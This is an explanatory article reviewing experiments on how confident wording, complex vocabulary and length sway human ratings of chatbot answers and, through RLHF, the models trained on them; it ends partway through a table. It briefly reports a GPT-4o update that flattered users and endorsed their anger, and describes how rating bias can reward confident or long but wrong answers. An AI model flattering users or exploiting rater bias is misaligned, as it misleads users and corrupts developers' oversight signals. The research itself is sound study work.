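# Experiments on how assertiveness, complexity and length change human ratings of AI answers

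## What do these experiments vary, and what do they measure?

Companies and researchers who build AI chatbots ask people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' answers. Crowd raters are recruited online and have no special training. Raters should reward accurate and useful answers, but they also notice how confident an answer sounds, how advanced its vocabulary is and how long it is. Several experiments have varied these features, or added factual errors to answers, to measure how much the ratings change.

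Take the question of when the Suez Canal opened. The year was 1869; in 1859 the digging began. Here are four possible answers.

| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Assertive and wrong | The Suez Canal opened in 1859. There is no doubt about this date. |
| Hedged and correct | I'm not sure, but I think it opened in 1869. |
| Long and wrong | The Suez Canal opened in 1859. It runs through Egypt from Port Said on the Mediterranean to Suez on the Red Sea, and it spares ships between Europe and Asia the voyage around Africa. |
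| Short and correct | 1869. |

A rater who knows the date, or looks it up, can see which answers are wrong. A hurried rater who does neither can judge the answers only by how they are written. The long answer is hard even for a careful rater to judge, because everything in it except the date is true.

### How ratings shape models

Developers use ratings to compare models and to train them. Public websites called arenas show a visitor two answers from unnamed models, take a vote, and combine many votes into a ranking. The usual way to train models on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they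 adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high scores.

Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training the reward model finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. The formula has no term for truth. If raters pick long answers more often than the content deserves, the best-fitting scores will include some credit for length, and the third step then trains the chatbot to write longer answers.

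Lambert adds that the chosen answer in such data is often incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternative shown. Developers have other signals, such as programs that can often check results in mathematics. But leading laboratories still value human preference data highly, and the tastes of the people who supply it can influence the finished product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI thought that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably made the problem worse.

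### The features under study

Assertiveness is how confidently an answer is worded, whether or not it is accurate. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from a model's internal certainty, which is the probability the model assigns to its own output. An answer can sound confident when the model's internal certainty is low, and readers normally can't tell because they see only the wording.

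Some of this confidence comes from set phrases. A hedge expresses doubt ("I'm not sure, but"), a strengthener expresses certainty ("I'm certain that"), and a plain statement has neither. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, use the same division but call hedges weakeners. A paragraph can also sound authoritative without any strengtheners, so a list of phrases doesn't cover everything that makes an answer assertive.

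Complexity is how difficult an answer's words and sentences are, including its technical vocabulary. Readability formulas estimate it from features such as sentence length and syllables per word. Length is even easier to measure, in words or tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), but harder to interpret, because extra words may repeat a point or add something the user wanted to know.

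A planted error is a factual mistake that experimenters put into an answer so they know what is wrong with it. It can be as small as a wrong number or as serious as harmful advice. Most of the experiments aim for matched answers, which answer the same question and differ only in the feature under study. Most of the experiments' difficulties come from trying to change that feature without changing anything else.

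### Quality, factuality and reliance

Experimenters can measure people's responses to an answer in three ways. A quality score is a single overall judgment, given on a scale or as a choice between two answers. For a factuality judgment, people decide whether the answer contains a factual error. Belief or reliance is whether they then accept the answer, act on it, or check it.

These can differ for the same rater. A rater might read the long Suez answer, notice the wrong year, and still give it four points out of five for quality because the rest is informative. That rater has judged the answer's factuality correctly and will not repeat the date to anyone. A high quality score for a wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the rater believed the error.

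They also differ in what counts as a mistake. Preferring more detail or simpler words may be sensible, but overlooking a false date is a mistake however the answer is written. Reliance is less clear-cut, because a hedge can be useful information. If a model mostly expresses doubt when it is wrong, it makes sense for a reader to check its doubtful answers. Relying on the wording does harm only when the confidence it expresses doesn't match whether the answer is correct.

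Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of raters score quality from 1 to 5 and a second group mark errors with a yes or no, so that no rater's judgment of one could influence their judgment of the other. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, asked raters to choose between two answers, with ties allowed, and also collected separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Zhou and colleagues measured reliance by having participants decide whether to trust an AI system's answer or look the matter up later.

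### Four ways of making the variants

The simplest way to get a confident and an unsure answer to the same question is to ask a model for both. Experimenters add an instruction about style and hide it from the raters. Hosking and colleagues, for example, told models to write as if they were unfamiliar with a topic or as if they knew it very well. The question and the model stay the same, and the results read like ordinary chatbot answers, but the content can change along with the style. A model that writes as if unsure may make fewer claims, and so have fewer to get wrong, or it may decline to answer.

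Changing one style can also change others. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for one style at a time and had another model judge what else had shifted. In everyday conversation, a request to be friendly made most of the models' answers less professional. The researchers largely controlled length by averaging the word count of five answers written without any style request, then asking for about that many words in every later version. The number of claims in an answer and its usefulness have no equally simple measure.

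Planting errors lets experimenters know which answers are wrong, which a hidden instruction does not. Wu and Aji had the model GPT-4 write answers of about 100 or 50 words, some correct and some with errors of a chosen severity, and then checked and edited the texts by hand. But the errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. In their sample answers about coping with stress, the version with minor errors names an apparently made-up meditation professional, which a rater could discover only by searching. The version with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day, which many readers would reject on sight. A rater could therefore catch the coffee error and miss the name without checking anything. The versions also give different advice, and a 50-word answer has to leave out things that a 100-word answer can include.

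A third approach begins with a finished answer and has a model rewrite it in another style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, turned a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting preserves the topic and most of the claims far better than writing two answers from scratch. But the rewriter rarely changes only one thing. In the same paper, the longer version of a one-line answer on the benefits of exercise adds jogging, a minimum of thirty minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. It also replaces the claim that exercise improves health with the claim that people "may" see benefits. The longer answer therefore has more information, harder words and a hedge. Rewriters also tend to correct typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, try to cancel this side effect by rewriting the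 text a second time, back to its original style.

Adding a phrase in front of an answer gives the tightest control, because every word after the phrase, and therefore every fact, can stay the same. Zhou and colleagues used openings such as "I think it's" in questions about the capitals of little-known countries. But this method tests a narrow and slightly artificial kind of assertiveness. People and chatbots usually convey confidence throughout a text, and a doubtful opening followed by a polished, detailed paragraph can sound odd, which can itself lower ratings. The method also doesn't help with studying complexity.

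Experimenters can combine these techniques, for instance by planting an error and then putting a hedge in front of it.

### Why ordinary votes cannot settle the question

Arenas already collect many votes, but counting how often the longer answer wins can't show whether raters prefer length, so an experiment is still needed. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Raters who don't care about length could produce the same result if they always chose the more complete answer and the longer answer was more complete in 72% of pairs. Completeness would then be a confounder, which is a second difference between the answers that could explain the result instead of the feature under study.

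Statistical adjustment is of limited help. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed more than 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, and estimated the roles of length, formatting and language together. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the estimated role of each feature depends on which others the analysis includes. Zilinskas and colleagues also warn that longer answers may be more complete, in which case adjusting for length removes some of the quality along with any bias. The votes measure which answers people liked, not whether the answers were true.

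*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. In 99.3% of the pairs, the document with the higher intended quality was also longer, so lawyers who judged only by length could have cast nearly the same votes as lawyers who judged only by quality. Yang and colleagues later regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the best ones and asked lawyers to judge again. They caution that even this does not isolate the effect of length, because the added words may contain useful analysis and the regeneration may have altered quality in other ways.

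For assertiveness, the direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Hosking and colleagues point out that if confident answers receive high quality scores, the confidence may have raised the scores, or good answers may seem more confident to people. An experimenter can rule out the second explanation by assigning the style in advance, provided that nothing else changes with it.

### Knowing which answers are wrong

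Even when an experiment controls style, it needs a trusted record of which answers are wrong to show that raters miss errors. Suppose raters report errors in 10 of 100 assertive answers and in 20 of 100 hedged ones, and every report is right. If 30 of the assertive answers and 20 of the hedged ones contain errors, the raters missed errors in 20 assertive answers and in no hedged ones. If the true numbers are 10 and 20, the raters missed nothing, and the assertive answers were more accurate. The raters' reports are the same in both cases.

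For trivia questions, an experimenter can use a reference work to establish which answers contain errors. If the errors were planted, the experimenter knows what they should be, but someone has to confirm that they are there. Wu and Aji noticed that GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors they had asked for. If the answers were written under a hidden instruction, someone has to label them. Hosking and colleagues labelled a subset of 300 examples themselves, and they describe their labels as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate. Labellers read the same confident or hesitant prose as the raters, so it might sway them too.

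When an experiment compares only an assertive wrong answer with a hedged correct one, the difference in ratings combines the deduction for the error with the deduction for the hedge. If raters also see an assertive correct answer and a hedged wrong one, the experimenter can estimate each deduction separately. The assertive wrong answer gets the higher rating when raters deduct more for the hedge than for the error. This calculation assumes that the two deductions simply add up. They may not, since a rater who overlooks an error because the answer sounds sure will deduct nothing for it.

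## Do raters miss more errors in answers that sound sure or use complex language?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Hosking and colleagues. Crowd raters reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in hesitant ones, but when the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found more errors in the assertive answers. Complex language made no comparable difference. This evidence is thin because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, and the instructions that changed the style also changed the content.

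### How much factual errors lowered quality scores

The team began with answers written without any style instruction. The requests were to summarise news articles, describe products from a list of specifications, and answer how-to questions from the website WikiHow. Two versions of Cohere's Command model and the freely available Falcon 40B and MPT 30B responded to them. Including the original human-written text for each request, there were 900 answers.

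Hosking and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed them two answers to a request at a time. One group rated quality by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group looked for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, misreadings of the request, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. The instructions told the error raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they can't have checked many. The researchers paid them £0.60 per pair and report median earnings above £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes looking for all ten kinds of error in two answers.

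The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. They used a Lasso regression, which models the score as a starting value minus a deduction for each error that the second group reported:

quality ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here e₁ is 1 if raters reported the first kind of error and 0 if they didn't, w₁ is the deduction for that error, and so on. The method fits the deductions to the scores but penalises their total size, so any deduction that barely improves the fit drops to zero.

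Six of the ten kinds of error kept a deduction. The deduction was largest for refusals and much smaller for factual errors and misreadings of the request. Rarity does not explain this order, because the penalty, if anything, shrinks the deductions for rare errors more, and raters reported refusals in about 2% of answers but factual errors in about 6%.

People who score quality may care about truth but not notice a false statement, especially when nobody has asked them to look for one. The regression also depends on the error raters' reports, which were least consistent for factual errors. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect. Mistaken reports make the deduction for an error look smaller than it is. Suppose a fifth of all answers are wrong and each wrong answer loses one point. If the error raters flag 4% of the answers and half of those flags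 are mistaken, the flagged answers will score only about 0.3 points below the rest on average.

A check on the raters' attention revealed a different problem. In some pairs, one answer was text the same model had written for another request. Raters gave this off-topic answer the lower quality score more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in off-topic answers, even though pairing an answer with the wrong question doesn't make it false or self-contradictory.

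Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer and then see errors that fit it. Some raters may also have misunderstood the task. The instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request, but a rater who thought a description of one kettle was meant to describe another would find it false. Either way, raters' reports of factual errors partly reflect something else they disliked about the answer. Raters could likewise report errors in an answer partly because it sounds unsure.

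### Changing the style with hidden instructions

For the main experiment, the researchers kept the three kinds of request and the four models but replaced the human-written texts with answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF. Each model wrote some answers without a style instruction and others with one of four instructions that raters never saw. To vary assertiveness, the researchers told the models to be either cautious, defensive and uncertain or authoritative, assertive and persuasive. To vary complexity, they told the models to use either short words, as if writing for a child, or long words and technical terms, as if they were experts. The models wrote 1,500 answers, about 300 in each style.

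One group of raters again scored quality and another marked errors. A third group scored each answer from 1 to 5 for complexity and for how "assertive and persuasive" it was. Their scores confirmed that the instructions worked, but the two features were hard to separate. The raters scored answers in simple language as less assertive, and hesitant answers as less complex. A readability formula also showed the intended shift in complexity. To measure assertiveness, the researchers used a program that rates the sentiment of tweets, which is a rough substitute because a gloomy statement can still be confident.

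Scoring "assertive and persuasive" as a single item makes the result hard to interpret, because an answer can admit doubt and still persuade with good reasons, or sound certain and convince nobody. *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* (2025) notes that some research on people links assertiveness to certainty and some links it to persuasion. Raters can score assertiveness alone, as fourteen people did for 800 texts in a study by Ghafouri and colleagues. Individual scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with the average, which is decent agreement for a subjective judgment. In their experiment, Hosking and colleagues not only used the combined item but also told models to be persuasive, so any effect could come from the arguments in an answer as well as from its tone.

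### What the crowd found and what the authors found

The table compares the factual error rates the crowd reported with those Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in the 300 answers they labelled, excluding answers that refused the request. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Style instruction | Error rate, crowd | Error rate, authors | Crowd rate as a share of authors' rate | Wrong answers among those the authors labelled |
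|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 12 of 59 |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 6 of 48 |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 14 of 57 |
| Low complexity | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% | 15 of 60 |
| High complexity | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% | 11 of 59 |

The crowd reported far fewer errors than the authors in every style. Later studies that checked raters' work carefully have found much the same. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had people mark factual errors in chatbot answers on medical topics, then had medical experts and fact-checkers review possible errors. The first group had often missed errors that the reviewers confirmed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a second check of 500 summaries that earlier raters had labelled as consistent with their sources, which found inconsistencies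 in 128.

The task is hard even for a single sentence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which 475 Prolific participants researched individual sentences from answers by the model Gemini. Their verdicts matched carefully made reference labels 75.1% of the time. None of these three studies varied tone, so they support the general shortfall in the table but don't show whether assertiveness makes it worse.

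The authors found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in hesitant ones, but crowd raters reported them less than a third as often. If raters had noticed the same share of errors in both styles, and wrongly flagged the same share of correct answers, they should have reported more errors in the assertive answers. So something about the assertive answers must have made raters less likely to report an error, whether or not there was one.

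Misreadings of the request show a similar pattern. The crowd reported them in 8.5% of hesitant answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the authors found them in 14.6% and 19.3%. This result is useful because raters can spot a misreading by comparing the answer with the request on the screen, without looking anything up. However, the labels come from the same answers, so they don't independently confirm the pattern.

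### Why the shares are not detection rates

Some of the crowd's error reports may concern answers that were correct, so the percentages in the fourth column (57% for hesitant answers and 9% for assertive ones) may not be the shares of wrong answers that raters caught. Seven reports per hundred hesitant answers could mean seven errors found, or three errors found and four false alarms. The two rates also come from different sets of answers, because the crowd judged all of them and the authors labelled about a fifth.

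Each share is an upper limit, reached only if every one of the crowd's reports was right. If the authors' rates hold for all the answers, raters caught at most 9% of the wrong assertive answers and somewhere between 0% and 57% of the wrong hesitant ones. Calculating the actual detection rates would require the crowd's verdicts on the answers that the authors marked as wrong, but the published table contains only totals. The team released its data, so someone could in principle make that comparison.

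This leaves two explanations of the opposite movement. Raters may overlook errors in assertive answers, as Hosking and colleagues interpret it, or they may be too suspicious of hesitant answers and report errors that aren't there. The other kinds of error give the second explanation some support. Compared with the baseline, the crowd also marked more hesitant answers as irrelevant (14.6% against 6.3%), badly formatted (9.0% against 3.2%) and self-contradictory (2.7% against 0.2%). Hosking and colleagues' own labels moved in the same direction but by less, so part of the increase is real. The rest resembles what happened with off-topic answers, where raters who disliked an answer found several things wrong with it.

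The way the researchers combined verdicts may also exaggerate differences between styles. Each answer had about four error raters, and it counted as wrong if most of them reported an error, with a tie counting as half. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of noticing a given error, the combined verdict will register about 22% of errors. If an assertive tone lowers each rater's chance to 20%, that figure falls to about 10%. The published rate would then drop by more than half, although individual raters noticed only a third fewer errors.

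### How firm the numbers are

The numbers in the last column of the table are inferred from the reported percentages, which fit only certain whole numbers of answers. The researchers seem to have labelled 60 answers in each style and then removed the refusals. The contrast between hesitant and assertive answers therefore depends on only 6 wrong answers in one group and 14 in the other.

The gap between the authors' rate and the crowd's is 22.3 percentage points for assertive answers and 5.4 for hesitant ones, a difference of 16.9 points. A rough calculation from the published table puts the standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another, at about 7.7 points. The difference is about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the difference is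 real, but a second sample could easily produce a much smaller one.

The evidence is far weaker when assertive answers are compared with baseline ones. The gap is only 6.2 points wider for assertive answers, with a standard error of about 7.9 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large around four times in ten. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that raters treat assertive answers differently from hesitant ones, but almost none that making a normal chatbot answer more assertive hides its errors. The comparison with baseline answers is more relevant to developers, since few of them would release a chatbot that always writes as if it didn't know the topic.

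The crowd's own rates are more precise because they come from about 300 answers per style, before refusals are removed. Crowd raters reported factual errors in 7.1% of hesitant answers and 2.2% of assertive ones, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. So the safest conclusion is that crowd raters report more factual errors in hesitant answers. The claim that they are wrong to do so depends on the authors' labels.

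Those labels come from the three authors, who expected raters to miss more errors in assertive answers. Hosking (2024) explains in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* that they had a "vested interest" in the study and so checked every answer carefully. For the same reason, they could have searched assertive answers harder without meaning to. If they had passed only four of the 14 assertive answers they marked as wrong, the gap for assertive answers would have been slightly smaller than the baseline gap.

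A new version of the experiment could use outside labellers, some of them AI systems. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking model, which searches the web, matched the reference labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI raters with checking tools also agreed with the reference labels on long factual answers more often than human raters did. Cecil and Freedman advise against relying on AI alone, because their AI judge missed errors that people caught. An assertive tone might also influence an AI judge.

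### What else the instructions changed

The authors' labels show whether the number of errors changed with the style, but they don't control for other differences between the answers. Instructing the models to be hesitant raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of the main comparison because it is unclear what a factual error in a refusal would be, and they report that including them doesn't significantly change the conclusions. But without the refusals, the two groups of answers no longer cover quite the same requests. The assertive answers cover nearly all the requests, while the remaining hesitant answers are mostly for those the models were willing to attempt, which may be the easier ones.

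The hesitant answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which is how Hosking and colleagues explain their low error rate. One how-to question asked how to make sloe gin. Without a style instruction, the larger Command model gave a recipe with quantities and steps, but it described sloes as prune plums, which are a different fruit. When told to be assertive, it gave another recipe. When told to be hesitant, it said it knew little about sloe gin, outlined how distillers make ordinary gin, and suggested consulting a recipe website or a friend. The hesitant answer contains few details that could be wrong, and its most obvious fault is that it describes a different drink.

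An error could also be easier to notice in an answer that makes fewer claims, regardless of tone. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) suggests that people tend to accept a text when most of it is right. The study examined human verdicts on whether summaries were faithful to their sources. A single unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. Five AI models judged each sentence in four collections of summaries, and the human verdicts matched the average of those judgments more closely than they matched this strict rule. A manual check confirmed that many summaries people had passed contained real errors.

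Raters who judge an answer by its overall balance of true and false claims would produce the pattern in the table even if they ignored tone. They would be more likely to let a false claim pass when it is one of twelve in a long, assertive answer than when it is one of three in a short, hesitant one. Hosking and colleagues did not hold length or the number of claims constant, so their experiment can't separate this explanation from an effect of tone.

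### Complex language

Crowd raters reported factual errors at practically the same rate in simple answers (5.1%) and complex ones (4.4%). Hosking and colleagues had expected complex language to have the same effect as assertiveness, because readers might take someone who uses long words and technical terms for an expert and trust the content.

The authors' labels don't reveal a hidden effect either. If complexity concealed errors, the gap between the authors' error rate and the crowd's would be wider in complex answers. It was 14.3 points in complex answers and 19.9 points in simple ones. The simple answers also came across as less assertive, so if assertiveness hides errors, it too should have made the gap wider in complex answers.

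The finding does not rule out a moderate effect. By the same rough calculation as before, the gap could be up to about 10 points wider for complex answers than for simple ones. There is also little support for Hosking and colleagues' claim that complex answers contain fewer factual errors. They found 11 wrong answers in one group and 15 in the other, a difference of less than one standard error.

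Complexity did seem to affect how raters judged repetition. The authors found repetition in 15.2% of complex answers, but the crowd reported it in only 3.2%. In simple answers the rates were 1.7% and 0.3%. The difference between these gaps is about two standard errors, close to the figure for assertiveness and factual errors. Perhaps raters don't notice that a sentence repeats an earlier one when both are hard to read. But the comparison covered several kinds of error, which makes it more likely that one result of this size would occur by chance.

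One possible reason difficult language doesn't make people more trusting is that it has two opposite effects. Technical terms may suggest expertise, but plain sentences are easier to follow and may feel more believable for that reason. A randomised study of a brain-scan report, *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, supports the idea that plain language increases trust. Participants who didn't know that AI was involved rated a simplified version higher for trust than the original. This result doesn't support the idea that people generally believe a text more when it is harder to read. However, the simplified version also contained added explanations, so the higher ratings may not be due to vocabulary alone. The researchers also warn that higher trust doesn't show that a text is more reliable, and participants rated their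 trust without looking for errors.

### Assertiveness, length and quality scores

Across the answers, quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation. When Hosking and colleagues compared the styles directly, assertive and complex answers scored slightly above the baseline, and hesitant answers scored lowest.

These correlations are hard to interpret. The "assertive and persuasive" item encourages people to give a high score to any answer they find convincing, and such an answer is likely to get a high quality score too. Unhelpful answers also lower both scores. A user who asks for a sloe gin recipe and gets vague remarks about ordinary gin has good reason to be unhappy, however confident the remarks are. The comparison between styles can't separate a dislike of doubt from a dislike of answers that leave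 out what the user asked for. Hosking and colleagues also don't split the quality scores by whether an answer was correct, so these averages don't show how a wrong assertive answer fares against a correct hesitant one.

In the researchers' data, quality scores rose with answer length up to a point and then fell, and raters reported more repetition in the longest answers. Crowdworkers reported factual errors more often in short and long answers than in those of medium length. This is expected for long answers, since they make more claims, but the surprising result for short answers again suggests that raters report errors in answers they find unsatisfactory. These findings are correlations, because the researchers did not assign answer lengths.

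The people who looked for errors also scored each answer's overall quality afterwards. In almost every case, the reported errors correlated more strongly with their scores than with those of the group that scored quality alone. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, meaning that going through a list of errors makes people give those errors more weight. If so, a company could make factual errors count for more in its quality scores by asking raters to look for them first.

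But the comparison changes two things at once. One set of scores came from people who had just gone through the list and had also reported the errors themselves. Raters will lower a score for a mistake they believe is there, but not for one that only someone else sees. This alone would strengthen the correlation, even without priming. To isolate priming, one would have to compare both groups' quality scores with errors that a third group had reported.

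### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Hosking and colleagues posted their paper in September 2023, and current models are far more capable than the ones they used. Newer models may make subtler mistakes, which raters might find harder to notice in any tone. Few experiments vary how sure an AI system sounds. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, includes only three studies of how AI systems communicate confidence, with an average of 151 participants.

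*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found that the accuracy of a chatbot's medical advice had a strong effect on people's trust, while its tone had very little. The 115 participants saw 15 short exchanges in which the chatbot gave advice, confidently in eight and tentatively in seven. Five pieces of advice were inaccurate, and between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that each of these was accurate.

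This is weak evidence against an effect of tone, because participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it was supposed to sound tentative. The instructions that Hosking and colleagues used did produce a difference in tone that people noticed. Denecke and Gabarron also describe their study as exploratory. They did not test every combination of tone and accuracy, everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, and no clinician checked which advice was accurate.

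*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication, and it avoids several of the problems with the 2023 design. The researchers gave GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images, pictures with short descriptions of social situations and had it explain step by step whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They left some explanations intact and planted an error in others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Two people checked a sample and found the intended error in 95.8% of it.

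Park and colleagues then changed the tone by swapping words, using ones such as "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in a confident one. Each of 800 participants saw one explanation and reported whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average, so neither length nor the number of claims can explain the differences.

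As in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, people reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, and here the cause is easier to identify. The difference between hedged and confident explanations is again a little over two standard errors. In a statistical model that accounted for the type of error and the situation, the confident tone lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with the neutral tone.

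The percentages for each tone seem to combine intact and flawed explanations, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. Participants reported errors in 15.5% of the intact explanations and in 39% to 69% of the flawed ones, depending on the error. The average across the tones, about 46%, makes sense only if the intact ones are included. But fewer false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Intact explanations made up about a quarter of the total, so their false-alarm rate would have to fall by some 40 points to produce a 10-point drop overall, and it averaged only 15.5%. Most of the drop must come from participants failing to report errors in flawed explanations.

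The participants also behaved much like the raters who saw off-topic answers. When an intact explanation led to the moral verdict that the source collection lists as correct, 4% of them reported an error in it, compared with 27% when it led to the opposite verdict. People who disagree with a conclusion apparently tend to find fault with the reasoning, and moral questions give them more opportunity to do so than factual questions.

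Confident wording did not make participants agree more with the verdict. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement averaged 3.70 for hedged explanations, 3.85 for neutral ones and 3.78 for confident ones. Their trust in the system hardly changed either. Raters can therefore report fewer errors in a confident text without giving it a higher score.

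## Does a long answer with planted errors beat a short correct one?

Crowd raters narrowly preferred long answers with planted errors to short correct ones. Wu and Aji compared answers of about 100 words that contained several serious factual errors with correct answers of about 50 words. The long, wrong answers had an expected score of about 58% among crowd raters, where 50% is a draw, but only about 31% among raters with master's degrees. Most of the evidence suggests that the crowd raters didn't notice the errors, though the paper's title suggests that raters put style above substance.

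### Twelve kinds of answer

Wu and Aji started from 80 test questions that the developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, published. They dropped the questions about mathematics, coding and numerical estimation, which take expertise to check, and the role-play and writing tasks, where tastes differ. That left 40 questions that most adults could follow.

GPT-4 answered each question in 12 ways, writing six kinds of answer at about 100 words and again at about 50. One kind had no factual errors, one had a single minor error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major ones. The other two were factually correct but imitated learners of English, one with a few spelling mistakes and the other with at least five serious grammatical mistakes.

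The instructions for several minor errors and several major errors differed by one word. Both suggested made-up names, wrong numbers, incorrect facts or bad advice, so what counted as a major error was largely left to GPT-4. GPT-4 also had to list its errors separately, so the researchers could check the answers against the list. Three of the versions gave the following advice for the question about coping with stress.

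| Version | Advice |
|---|---|
| Correct | Exercise, eat well, sleep enough, relax (for example by meditating), and have friends, family or a professional to turn to. |
| Minor errors | Play tennis, do yoga or run a marathon. Sleep ten hours, eat three full meals and avoid caffeine. Meditate with a professional such as "John Zen". |
| Major errors | Drink ten cups of coffee a day, watch Netflix for at least five hours, attend Dr. Monty Farquhar's seminars, and practise "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. |

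These samples run to between 40 and 50 words, so they are presumably the short versions.

The crowd raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. All were in the United States and had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. They saw two answers side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie, but couldn't submit a vote in the first 20 seconds. The 12 kinds of answer make 66 pairs, and showing each pair for 40 questions in both left-right orders takes 5,280 comparisons. The 377 raters did an average of 14 comparisons each, so each comparison seems to have had one vote.

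A second group of 20 people judged a sample of 200 comparisons, each judging ten in about 20 minutes. They qualified by having a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country and had no special knowledge of the topics, so "educated raters" describes them better than "experts", the term Wu and Aji use.

### From votes to ratings

To summarise the votes, the researchers treated each kind of answer as a chess player and gave it an Elo rating. Every kind starts at 1000. If R(A) and R(B) are the current ratings of two kinds, the expected score of A is

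E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)).

After each vote, A's rating changes by 32 × (S − E(A)), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and E(A) is A's expected score. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If two kinds of answer are both rated 1000, the winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. A kind rated 1100 has an expected score of 64% against one rated 1000, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it loses. Because the order of the votes affects the result, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation with the votes in 10,000 random orders.

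The formula for E(A) is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units, with 174 Elo points equal to one point of a reward model's score. Unlike the Bradley–Terry probability, an expected score counts a tie as half a win. A score of 58% could mean 58 wins and 42 losses in 100 comparisons, or 36 wins, 20 losses and 44 ties. Both groups of raters declared ties more often than the AI judges did, so the share of outright wins for the long, wrong answers may be well below 58%.

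The crowd rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, 1025 to 970. That 55-point lead gives the long answers an expected score of 58%. The educated raters put the long answers 137 points behind, 892 to 1029, which gives them an expected score of 31%.

Both percentages are predictions from the ratings, not counts of votes. The crowd judged this pair 80 times, but the educated raters judged it only about three times, because their 200 comparisons had to cover 66 pairs. The predictions also draw on how each of the two kinds of answer did against the other ten. This assumes that every kind of answer has one overall quality that determines its chances against any other, which may not hold, since a rater might mind a short answer only when it is shown beside a longer one.

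### The exchange rate between length and errors

The table gives the ratings of the eight kinds of answer that vary in length and factual errors.

| Factual errors | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Educated, long | Educated, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |

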